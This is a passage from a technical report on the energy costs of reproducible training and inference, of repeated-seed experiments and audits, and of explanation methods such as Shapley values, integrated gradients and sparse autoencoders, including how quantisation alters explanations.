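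With this method, the time for a complete training step of a language model with 1 billion parameters was within 0.5% of the time with ordinary programs. Three 2,000-step runs produced identical parameters, and the model's error on new text was within the range for the other programs. Achanta tested the method on a single H100, so it has not yet been shown to work as well on thousands of chips.

The repeatable setting slowed older image classifiers much more, according to Zhuang and colleagues. It restricted the software to a narrow set of programs, when normally the software would have picked the fastest. Ten common classifiers, tested on three types of chip, took between 1.01 and 2.11 times their normal chip time. The worst case, a small classifier with unusually large filters on an old P100, took 7.46 times as long. The paper describes this as an overhead of "up to 746%", but the extra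 time was 646%.

Some chips avoid most of the problem by design. Zhuang and colleagues found no variation in accuracy between runs on Google's TPU v2 when they fixed the random seeds, although changing the order of the data still changed the rounding.

### What repeatable inference costs

A trained model can also give different answers to the same prompt, even when it always chooses the most likely next token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the company Thinking Machines Lab, reports 80 different answers in 1,000 attempts, according to a summary on OpenAI's forum.

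The company found that the main cause was the number of other people using the service. A server handles requests in batches, which saves time and energy because the chips read the model's parameters from memory only once per batch. The software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes, so the rounding in one person's answer depends on how many other requests arrive at the same time. Willison quotes the company as saying that this also happens on servers without GPUs.

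*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a rounding difference changed a model's answer. At the 280th token, one candidate token's score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, which put a different token in first place. The rest of the answer then diverged, because a model bases each new token on the ones before it. The change in score was the smallest possible, since neighbouring numbers of this size are 0.125 apart in the 16-bit format used. The batch contained only one request, so varying server load isn't the only cause of such differences. Formats with fewer digits save energy but make near-ties like this more common.

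Thinking Machines made the answers repeatable by adding the numbers in the same order for every batch size. mbgsec's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a partial copy of the company's post, reports that the normal test took 26 seconds, the first repeatable version 55 and an improved one 42. The improved version took 61.5% longer than the normal test. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) incorrectly describes this as a 61.5% loss of throughput (work done per second), which actually fell by 38%.

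LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports a smaller slowdown after the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, adopted and improved the method. Most of the remaining slowdown comes from attention and from multiplying large tables of numbers. *CoRun* (2026) reports the same pattern.

These methods slow down every request in a batch, even if only one user needs a repeatable answer. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of 931 tokens per second for 11 ordinary requests. When one of the 11 required a repeatable answer, SGLang's speed fell to 415. The researchers' own system produces tokens normally, then recalculates small groups in batches of a fixed size and replaces any tokens that differ. It reached 911 tokens per second in the same test. The check takes little time because the chip can recalculate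 many tokens at once and most answers need no corrections.

Qi and colleagues instead keep the size and layout of the batch constant while its contents change, so the standard programs add the numbers for a given request in the same order each time. The guarantee applies only to one combination of chip, software and batch size, and they tested only models that use all their parameters for every token.

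| Method of making inference repeatable | Extra time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Same order for every batch size, first improved version | 62% | mbgsec |
| The same approach in SGLang | 34% on average | LMSYS |
| The same approach in SGLang, other tests | 32–56% | Gond and colleagues |
| The same approach in vLLM, a similar program | 118–150% | Qi and colleagues |
| Constant batch size and layout in vLLM | 5–7% on average | Qi and colleagues |

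*EigenAI* (2026) reports an increase of only about 1.8% for its own system. The tests used different models, chips and workloads, so the table is a poor guide to which method is best, but it does show that the large early slowdowns were mostly due to software. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* similarly describes exact repeatability as a tractable engineering problem.

None of these works reports metered energy. If a server draws the same power throughout, a 34% slowdown increases its energy use by 34%. The increase is smaller if the chips spend the extra time waiting. As described earlier, Newkirk and colleagues measured a server with eight H100s drawing 7.8 kilowatts in demanding training and 1.8 kilowatts when idle. If the server drew only idle power during the extra time, a 34% slowdown would add 34% × 1.8 ÷ 7.8, or about 8%. The true increase is probably between 8% and 34%.

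The final training run of the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model from earlier sections used about 840 megawatt-hours, including the building's overhead. At constant power, a 12% slowdown would add about 100 megawatt-hours, and a 0.5% slowdown would add about 4.

Repeatability can also save some energy. If a run starts to go wrong, engineers can restart it from a checkpoint and be sure of seeing the same fault. Without repeatability, they may need several attempts, and can't easily tell whether a change fixed the problem or the fault just didn't recur. Qiang and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance, write that companies increasingly use repeatable training as standard for such reasons.

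### Repeating an experiment with different seeds

Making a run exactly repeatable doesn't show whether its conclusion would survive a different seed. To find out, researchers train the model several times with different seeds and average the results. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, and each run uses energy E, then for k runs:

standard error of the average = s ÷ √k

energy = k × E

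The standard error is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one. Halving it takes four times as many runs, and so four times the energy. If two methods get k runs each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is s × √(2 ÷ k), where s is the standard deviation of each method's results across runs.

In the *King Wen* experiments, researchers trained 30 copies of a small language model with different seeds, for five minutes each on one graphics card. They scored each copy by the number of bits it needed to encode a byte of text, so a lower score is better. The scores ranged from 1.732 to 1.773, with a standard deviation of 0.009. Two of the changes they had tested improved the score by 0.023 and 0.021. The paper dismisses both improvements as noise because they are smaller than the 0.041 gap between the best and worst seeds.

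This test is too strict. The range between the best and worst runs tends to grow as researchers add runs, so more evidence would make an improvement harder to establish. It is better to compare the gain with its standard error. With one run per method, the standard error is 0.009 × √2 ≈ 0.013, so a gain of 0.023 is 1.8 standard errors, which is suggestive but not convincing. With four runs per method, the standard error falls to 0.006, and the same gain would be 3.6 standard errors, which would be strong evidence.

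Researchers can estimate in advance how many runs they will need. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

k = 16 × (s ÷ d)²

The table applies this to a standard deviation of 0.009. At its rated 160 watts, the graphics card used in the experiments takes about 13 watt-hours for a five-minute run. The last column shows what the same number of runs would use at 840 megawatt-hours each, if results for the large model varied by the same amount, which they may not.

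| True difference | Runs per method | Energy for both methods, small model | Energy for both methods, 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4 | 0.1 kilowatt-hours | 6,700 megawatt-hours |
| 0.01 | 13 | 0.3 kilowatt-hours | 22,000 megawatt-hours |
| 0.005 | 52 | 1.4 kilowatt-hours | 87,000 megawatt-hours |

Saving energy therefore conflicts most with reproducibility when researchers test small improvements to large models. A student can find out whether a difference of 0.005 in a small model is real using about as much electricity as an oven uses in an hour. For a large model, hardly anyone would pay for enough runs to check even a difference of 0.02.

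Measuring a model's accuracy for a minority group can take more training runs than measuring its overall accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs of celebrities and found that its accuracy for older people varied up to 3.3 times as much between runs as its overall accuracy. Measuring both to the same precision would take up to about 11 times (3.3²) as many runs for older people. A laboratory that trains a model only once to save energy could therefore report a reliable overall score but an unreliable one for a minority.

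Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the number of runs needed, because some of the variation then cancels out, but the size of this saving is uncertain. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (Thomas, 2026) describes seven additional training runs of a small language model, which suggested that the initial parameters caused much of the variation and later randomness little. If that holds more widely, starting both methods from the same parameters would help a lot. But in Morin and Willetts's tests, 55% of the variance remained with fixed seeds, so shared seeds could remove at most 45% of the variance and save at most 45% of the runs.

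### Checking a run that is too expensive to repeat

Developers can test a method on smaller models before using it in a large run. A model with a thirtieth of the parameters and a thirtieth of the training text needs 1/900 of the calculation. If the chips worked equally efficiently, twenty such runs would use about 19 megawatt-hours, compared with 840 for the full 30-billion-parameter model. The small runs save energy on average if they reduce the chance of wasting the full run by more than 2.3 percentage points.

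An improvement in a small model may shrink or disappear in a larger one. Repeating the small runs makes the small-scale result more certain but doesn't show whether it holds at larger scales. Developers can get some evidence of that by training models of several sizes and checking whether the improvement persists as size increases. For example, they could run ten seeds at the smallest size, three at a medium size and one at a larger size, though they would still have to extrapolate from there to the full model.

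An auditor can also rerun only part of the training. If the developers saved a checkpoint every hour, the 30-day run has 720 one-hour segments. To check one, the auditor loads the checkpoint at its start, trains for an hour on the recorded data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. This takes about 1.2 megawatt-hours. Keeping all the checkpoints on disk for a year adds only 2.7 megawatt-hours, as calculated in an earlier section.

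Suppose an auditor reruns 36 of the 720 segments, chosen at random, which takes 5% of the energy of the full run. If 36 of the 720 are faulty, the auditor has about an 85% chance of finding at least one. If only one is faulty, the chance is 5%. Random reruns are therefore likely to catch widespread errors or invented records but unlikely to catch a single brief fault.

Exact repeatability makes this kind of audit much simpler, because any difference then indicates a problem. Without it, the auditor must decide how much difference is normal. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) describes a system in which the developer keeps a log that lets an auditor repeat the training on a different type of chip. It worked between all pairs of three Nvidia GPUs. Such a comparison can easily fail. In the paper's example, an older chip given the same seed as newer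 ones produced the same list of random numbers for lists of up to 40,960 entries, but a different list at 40,961.

A partial rerun can confirm that the developers trained the model the way they described, but not that another seed would have led to the same conclusion.

Testing the finished model is the check that uses the least energy. Processing 10 million tokens of test questions with the 30-billion-parameter model takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That would use half a kilowatt-hour at the efficiency of the training run, or about five if inference were only a tenth as efficient. Outsiders can run this test only if the developer publishes the model or gives them access to it.

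### Does sharing models save energy?

Developers who publish a model's parameters, training data and logs make their results easier to check. They may also save energy, because other laboratories can adapt the published model instead of training their own. *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)* (Leventi-Peetz and Östreich, 2022) describes a similar proposal, in which each expensive model is trained only once and other researchers make their adaptations transparent and reproducible with modest resources.

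Publishing models and training records could save a lot of energy. The final training runs of the Olmo 3 models used 1,947 megawatt-hours, and the whole project used about 12,300. A laboratory that would otherwise have repeated the final runs saves the 1,947 megawatt-hours by using the published models. If the published records also let it skip the experiments and failed attempts, it could save most of the 12,300. Logs may be particularly useful, since a record of what didn't work can keep others from trying it again.

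Publishing the results of repeated runs also saves energy. Once a team has published how much a model's results vary across 30 random seeds, other researchers using the same set-up can plan their comparisons without repeating all 30 runs.

But the number of downloads doesn't measure the energy saved, because most people who download a large model could never have trained one. If 10,000 people download the Olmo 3 models and only two would otherwise have trained something similar, sharing saves about 3,900 megawatt-hours of final training rather than 19 million. There may also be a rebound effect, since free models encourage people to adapt and run models when they would otherwise have done neither. There seems to be no reliable estimate of the net effect.

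Sharing can also make errors harder to notice. If 50 research groups adapt the same published model, their results all depend on one training run with one seed, and any peculiarity of that run could affect all 50. Woods similarly warns that a whole field can tune its methods to a few popular test datasets. An independent training run would use more energy, but it would provide evidence of whether the results depend on the original run.

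Researchers often share only part of what others need to repeat their work. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich cite a review of 400 papers from two leading AI conferences, which found that researchers had shared the code for only 6% of the papers and the test data for about a third. They also note that code written for one version of TensorFlow, a popular program for training models, may not run on the next. A developer who wants others to repeat a calculation years later has to preserve the whole software environment as well as the code.

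### Which checks compete with saving energy

Saving energy can lead to more checking or less, depending on whether electricity or node-hours limit the laboratory. In an example from the first section, an operator lowered the chips' power, so each run used 12% less energy but took 10% longer. With a fixed amount of electricity, a laboratory could then do 1 ÷ 0.88 = 1.14 times as many runs, which would reduce its standard errors by about 6%. If it instead had a fixed number of node-hours, as is more typical at public supercomputing centres, it could do only 1 ÷ 1.1 = 0.91 times as many, and its standard errors would rise by about 5%.

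Cost does limit how thoroughly researchers check their results. Zhuang and colleagues trained ten copies of most of their classifiers but only five on ImageNet, a large collection of images, because training on it was more expensive. An energy-saving policy wasn't necessarily the reason, since researchers usually run short of machine time or money before they reach an energy limit.

| Check on the 30-billion-parameter model | Energy, in megawatt-hours | What it can reveal |
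|---|---|---|
| Test the finished model on 10 million tokens | less than 0.01 | Whether the reported scores are right |
| Train 20 models with 1/30 of the parameters and text | 19 | Whether a method works at small scale |
| Rerun 36 of 720 hourly segments | 42 | Widespread faults or false records |
| Repeat the full run with a new seed | 840 | Whether the result depends on the seed |
| Compare two methods with four full runs each | 6,700 | Whether one method is better at full scale |

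The last two checks conflict with saving energy. More efficient chips and software reduce the energy they need, but a laboratory that simply cuts its energy use will probably drop them first. Repeatable inference also conflicts with efficiency when it slows down every user's requests, although newer methods have made the slowdown small. The first three checks use at most 5% of the energy of a full run and can prevent much larger waste. A laboratory under pressure to save energy has good reason to do more of them, and to publish its models and logs so that others can do them too.

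## Does saving energy make models harder to explain?

Saving energy doesn't generally make models harder to explain. The simplest models are often the easiest to understand and also use the least energy. The two goals conflict more in large neural networks, where explaining one output can take thousands of times as much calculation as producing it. Compressing a network to save energy can also change the explanations, even if its accuracy stays the same.

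Explainability is the degree to which people can be told correctly why a model gave an output. A convincing explanation may be false. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (Gomes, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a faulty self-driving car that stops whenever it rains. If a second model produces the explanations and has learned which ones people like, its explanation may be that the car stopped for a red light.

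The effect of saving energy depends on how a model is explained. Some models are simple enough for people to follow directly. For more complex models, a separate program can explain an output, usually by scoring how much each input contributed to it. Researchers can also study a network's internal workings to find out what its parts do.

### Models that are understandable by design

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone can see how much each input contributed. With 20 inputs, a prediction takes about 40 FLOP. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an applicant's income is above a certain level, and a tree five tests deep needs only five comparisons.

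Using such a model instead of a language model saves a lot of energy. Suppose a bank describes each loan application in 500 tokens and sends it to the hypothetical 30-billion-parameter model from earlier sections. Processing each application takes 3 × 10¹³ FLOP, about 750 billion times as many as the linear model needs.

The main objection is that simple models can't represent complicated patterns. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of patterns a model can fit. The paper's example is language, which needs very expressive models because its structure is complex and largely unknown.

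Simple models tend to be only slightly less accurate than complex ones on tables where each column already means something, such as age, income or temperature, and the columns' effects roughly add up. They are much less accurate on images, sound and text, where a single pixel or letter means little. A developer can check by training a simple model and a complex one on the same table and comparing their accuracy on new data, which takes little energy for models of this size.

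Gambhir and colleagues suggest that the best model for science is often the most interpretable one that is just expressive enough for the task. They also note that models people can easily approximate are usually easy for computers to run. Physicists sometimes train a complex network and then distil it into a faster, more interpretable one, for example to select collisions at the Large Hadron Collider in real time.

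But a model that uses little energy can still be hard to understand. A decision tree 20 questions deep needs 20 comparisons per prediction, yet it can have more than a million end points. Gomes and colleagues point out that even when people can see the whole tree, they may not be able to tell which inputs push the result up or down, and that the problem is worse for a "random forest", which combines many trees.

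### Counting the work of an explanation

Shapley values are a popular way to explain a prediction after the fact. They come from game theory, where they divide a prize fairly among players who won it together. Here the inputs are the players and the prediction is the prize. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) gives the formula for an input i, which is, in slightly simpler notation:

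value of i = sum over all S of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of inputs, S is any set of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is its size, and f(S) is the model's average output when only the inputs in S are known. The formula averages what input i adds to the output across every order in which the inputs could become known.

Suppose a model predicts house prices from floor area and location. It predicts $200,000 with neither input, $260,000 with only the area, $240,000 with only the location and $320,000 with both. The area raises the prediction by $60,000 if it is added first and by $80,000 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, $70,000. The same calculation gives $50,000 for the location. The two values add up to $120,000, the difference between the prediction with neither input and the prediction with both.

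This took four evaluations, one for each set of known inputs. For n inputs there are 2ⁿ sets, so 20 inputs need 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 evaluations. Each evaluation may take many runs of the model, because the program must average over possible values of the unknown inputs. The experiments in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used 100 background examples for this averaging, which would mean about 105 million runs for 20 inputs.

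Even with one run per evaluation, exact Shapley values quickly become impractical for a language model as its input grows. For the 30-billion-parameter model, one run on 20 tokens takes 1.2 × 10¹² FLOP, or about a thousandth of a watt-hour at the efficiency of its training run. Explaining the next token exactly would use about 1 kilowatt-hour, and each additional input token more than doubles this. At 40 tokens, it would take 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, two and a half times as many as the final training run.

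Programs therefore estimate Shapley values from a sample of the possible orders. With 20 random orders and 20 inputs, this takes 20 × 20 = 400 runs of the model. Decision trees are an exception, because a program can use the tree's structure to calculate exact values quickly.

Integrated gradients work differently. The program starts from a neutral input, such as a blank image, and changes it to the real one in small steps. At each step it measures how sensitive the output is to each input:

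score of i = (real value − neutral value) × average sensitivity over all steps

Each step takes one forward pass through the model and one backward pass, which traces the output back to the inputs and needs about as much calculation. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of inputs. *Efficient Explanations from Empirical Explainers* (Schwarzenberg, Feldhus and Möller, 2021) cites a finding that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough.

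A third method, LIME, makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on each and fits a simple model to the results.

| Method | Passes for 20 inputs | Passes for 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction without an explanation | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps | 40 | 40 |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 100 | 100 |
| Shapley values from 20 random orders | 400 | 2,000 |
| LIME with 5,000 altered copies | 5,000 | 5,000 |
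| Exact Shapley values, one run per set | 1,048,576 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Explaining every output with 20 steps of integrated gradients multiplies the total computation by 41, while explaining only one output in 100 adds 40%.

Explaining a model's predictions can eventually use more energy than training the model did. Schwarzenberg and colleagues consider a classifier that trains on 100,000 examples ten times, which takes 2 million forward and backward passes. Integrated gradients with 20 steps would exceed this after 50,000 explanations, and sampled Shapley values for texts of 512 tokens would exceed it after 195.

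Large language models are much further from that point because their training is so long. For the 30-billion-parameter model, explaining one output token after a 1,000-token prompt takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP with 20 steps. More than 400 million such explanations would be needed to match the compute used in the final training run.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) describes LIME and SHAP (a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values) as impractical for language models unless only a handful of cases need explaining. Gradient methods are faster, but they need access to the model's parameters, which most commercial developers don't give. The paper's own method does most of its computation before the first explanation, so each later one takes almost no extra computation. In one test, it produced 101 explanations in the time SHAP took to produce its seven fastest.

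These comparisons are based on passes or time, and few measured energy figures exist. *The Cost of Understanding*, a 2023 study, used the CodeCarbon tracker on models for cancer, buildings' energy use and object detection. According to a reviewer's report on the study, explainability can help reduce a model's energy use during development. This is probably because explanations show which inputs hardly matter, so developers can leave them out and train a smaller model. There seems to be no comparable study that measures the energy used by explanations for large language models.

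### Cheaper explanations

One way to save energy is to choose the test runs more carefully. *Green LIME* (2025) does this with design of experiments, a branch of statistics for getting the most information from a limited number of tests.

Schwarzenberg and colleagues instead trained "empirical explainers", models that imitate a computationally intensive explanation method. They copied the classifier they wanted to explain and replaced the copy's last layer with one that scores each word or word fragment. They then trained the copy on explanations from that method until its scores came close to the originals. The finished explainer needs only one forward pass.

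They tested this on four language classifiers. The reference scores come from running the compute-heavy method with its full number of samples (steps or random orders). The last column shows how many samples that method needed before its scores were closer to the reference than the imitation's were.

| Task and number of texts | Costly method | Time for costly method | Time for imitation | Samples needed to beat the imitation |
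|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions in film reviews, 25,000 | Integrated gradients | 7 h 17 min | 7 min 14 s | more than 5 of 20 |
| Topics of news articles, 7,600 | Integrated gradients | over 2 h 15 min | 3 min 16 s | 18 of 25 |
| Logical relation between sentences, 10,000 | Sampled Shapley values | 48 h 22 min | 2 min 5 s | more than 10 of 20 |
| Paraphrases, 8,000 | Sampled Shapley values | over 18 h | 2 min 19 s | more than 19 of 20 |

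The times somewhat exaggerate the advantage because the slower methods processed one text at a time while the imitations worked in batches. For news articles and paraphrases, the two also ran on different chips. Comparing the number of passes is fairer. For the sentence task, a slower method needed about 1,100 passes to explain a 100-token text, and the imitation needed one pass for similar accuracy. The imitation needed about 0.09% as many passes, although the paper reports 0.9%.

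The imitations sometimes made serious mistakes. In one positive film review, the explainer counted the word "tormented" strongly against a positive classification, but integrated gradients gave it little weight. Schwarzenberg and colleagues suspect that the explainer had learned how such words usually affect the classification and took too little account of the particular text. They advise against using imitations where an explanation must have guaranteed properties. They did not test the imitations on kinds of text absent from training.

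Training an imitation also takes energy. According to the paper, the time saved soon makes up for the training time, which is at most seven hours. But the researchers first had to generate training examples with the slower original method, which took over 600 chip-hours for the sentence task. Because that method takes about 17 seconds per explanation, the imitation saves time overall only after about 125,000 explanations, or about 36,000 for the film reviews. An empirical explainer is therefore useful for a busy service but wasteful for an audit of a few hundred decisions.

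### Studying a network's internal workings

Scores for inputs don't show what happens inside the network, so researchers who want to know study its activations, the numbers each layer produces. Activations are hard to interpret because each one may respond to several unrelated things. According to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), a suggested cause is that a network represents more concepts than a layer has numbers, so the concepts have to overlap.

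A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of "features", most of which are zero for any given token, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. In training it minimises

(rebuilding error)² + λ × number of non-zero features

where λ sets how strongly the training favours short explanations. Researchers then look at the texts that activate each feature and try to name it. One feature that Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) presents responds to online scams and fraudulent emails.

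Google DeepMind has released two large collections of these tools for its open Gemma models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 autoencoders for Gemma 2, or over 2,000 counting versions with different numbers of active features. Training them took over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, and the researchers stored about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations. OpenAI's paper *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) puts GPT-3's training compute at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, so Gemma Scope took at least 6.3 × 10²² FLOP.

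This can be compared with training the Gemma 2 models themselves, using the parameters and tokens in *Gemma 2* (2024):

2B: 6 × 2.6 billion parameters × 2 trillion tokens ≈ 0.03 × 10²⁴ FLOP

9B: 6 × 9.2 billion × 8 trillion ≈ 0.44 × 10²⁴ FLOP

27B: 6 × 27.2 billion × 13 trillion ≈ 2.12 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Gemma Scope took about 2.4% as much compute as training all three models, but it covers only a few layers of the largest one. It covers every layer of the two smaller models, and it took 13% as much compute as training those two. Both percentages are slightly too high because the two smaller models learned from a larger model's outputs, and the calculation leaves out the compute for running that larger model.

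Gemma Scope 2 covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's announcement reports that the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over 1 trillion parameters for the project, but it gives no figure for compute. If each parameter was trained on 8 billion tokens, a common amount in the first Gemma Scope collection, the training would have taken about 5 × 10²² FLOP. The token counts in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) imply that training the four larger Gemma 3 models took about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

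| | Gemma Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the tools, in FLOP | at least 6.3 × 10²² | roughly 5 × 10²² (estimate) |
| Compute for training the models, in FLOP | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Tools' compute relative to the models' | 2.4% | roughly 1.5% |
| Stored data, in petabytes | 22.5 | 110 |
| Energy to store it on disk for a year, in megawatt-hours | 205 | 1,000 |

Storing activations may use more energy than training the tools. Training Gemma Scope took 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, which would use about 51 megawatt-hours at the efficiency of the 30-billion-parameter model's training run. Storing its activations would use as much in three months. The actual training probably used more than 51 megawatt-hours, because much of it ran on older chips.

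Lieberum and colleagues found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once, presumably in money. The keep-or-recompute rule from the section on storage compares energy instead. By that rule, storing one autoencoder's training data for the 9-billion-parameter model for up to about six weeks uses less energy than regenerating it once. Researchers may reuse the data many times to train different versions, which would justify storing it longer.

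Tools that follow a calculation through several layers need more compute. In a simple version, the compute needed grows with the square of the number of layers, according to *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). The researchers reduced this to roughly proportional growth by skipping features that are zero, and saved more time by starting from autoencoders already trained on single layers.

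The company that trained a model can afford a few per cent of the training compute, but a university would struggle much more to pay for it. Publishing the tools spreads the compute used to build them over everyone who uses them. A laboratory with a small energy budget can also use simpler methods, such as training a small classifier to detect one concept in the activations. This takes far less compute, but the researchers have to know in advance what they are looking for.

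It is uncertain how much this use of energy helps explain models. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that autoencoders introduce errors and miss some features, and that researchers have not agreed on how to measure the quality of autoencoders. The team has also made basic research on such tools a lower priority, according to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*.

### Does compression change the explanations?

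Developers often save energy by storing a finished model's parameters with fewer bits, which is called quantisation. Each pass through the model then uses less energy, so producing explanations also takes less energy. But a compressed model may reach the same answers in a different way from the original.

Rabbi, Farabe and Rahman (2026), in *Same Predictions, Different Reasons*, tested this on five image classifiers. They trained each one to tell pizza from steak and, separately, to distinguish two kinds of vehicle in pictures from Bangladesh. They reduced the parameters from 32 bits to 8 and to 4, and compared explanations before and after using Grad-CAM, which produces a heatmap from the network's last image-processing layer, and LIME, which scores regions of the image. The table shows the average correlation with the original model's explanations, where 1 means a perfect match.

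| Classifier | Grad-CAM, 8 bits | Grad-CAM, 4 bits | LIME, 8 bits | LIME, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet161 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| VGG19 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| ResNet18 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

EfficientNet-B0 remained competitively accurate at 8 bits, but its LIME explanations had little in common with the originals. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 had the least stable explanations, and of the five classifiers, they were also the two designed with the most concern for saving computation. This may be a coincidence, since there were only five classifiers and two simple tasks. A changed explanation also isn't necessarily worse, since it may correctly describe a changed model.

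Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, found a similar effect inside a language model. He rounded the parameters of Gemma 2 2B and read the activations with a Gemma Scope autoencoder made for the original model. A feature "survived" if its activity before and after rounding, measured on the same text, had a correlation above 0.9. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

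| Bits per parameter | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 27.7% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12.4% |

At 7 bits, the model predicted text slightly better than before, even though almost a fifth of its features had changed noticeably. Most of the features that failed the test at 6 bits were blurred rather than lost. Features with high peak activity in the original model were much more likely to survive.

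Duan used the simplest kind of rounding, and more careful methods might do less damage. Duan also used the same autoencoder throughout, so the compressed model may still contain some features in a form the autoencoder can't detect. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) distinguishes such "redirected" features from ones that also become weaker.

Compression seems to do less harm to the explanations that language models write about their own answers. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) reports that compression reduced the quality of these explanations by at most 8.5%. Large compressed models also gave faithful explanations more often than small uncompressed ones, so a developer who needs faithful explanations may do better with a compressed large model than a small one at full precision.

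The risk is greatest when developers explain the original model and then release a compressed one. They can avoid it by running the explanation method on the version people will use. Checking whether an existing autoencoder still works takes little energy. Duan's test used 500,000 tokens. Running both versions of the model on them would take about 4 watt-hours, assuming the same efficiency as the 30-billion-parameter model's training run.

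### Why retrained copies can have different explanations

Two copies of a model that differ only in the random choices made during training can give the same answer for different reasons. This often happens when several inputs carry nearly the same information. Suppose a house's floor area and number of rooms almost always rise together. One copy of a pricing model may rely on the area and the other on the number of rooms. Their predictions will be nearly identical, but Shapley values will attribute them to the area in one copy and to the number of rooms in the other. Each explanation is correct for its copy, but neither shows which input determines house prices.

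The explanation method can also add variation. Sampled Shapley values depend on which orders the program draws, and LIME depends on how it alters the input. Duan cites a finding that autoencoders trained on identical data with different seeds learn substantially different features. To separate these causes, researchers can explain the same copy several times and compare the variation among those explanations with the differences between copies.

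Fixing all the random choices removes the variation but doesn't make an explanation right. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich got consistent results from a trained image classifier on different computers. But when it identified a cat and a toy poodle in a picture of a cat and a spaniel, the heatmaps for both highlighted the area around the same paws. When they cut out the paws, the score for "Persian cat" rose from 0.5% to 3% (their text gives 30%, but their table of scores lists 0.030). If the paws had been the main evidence for the cat, removing them should have lowered the score.

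Checking whether an explanation holds across separately trained copies of a model requires training the model again, which uses as much energy as the repeated runs in the previous section. An explanation of a large model therefore usually describes one particular copy.
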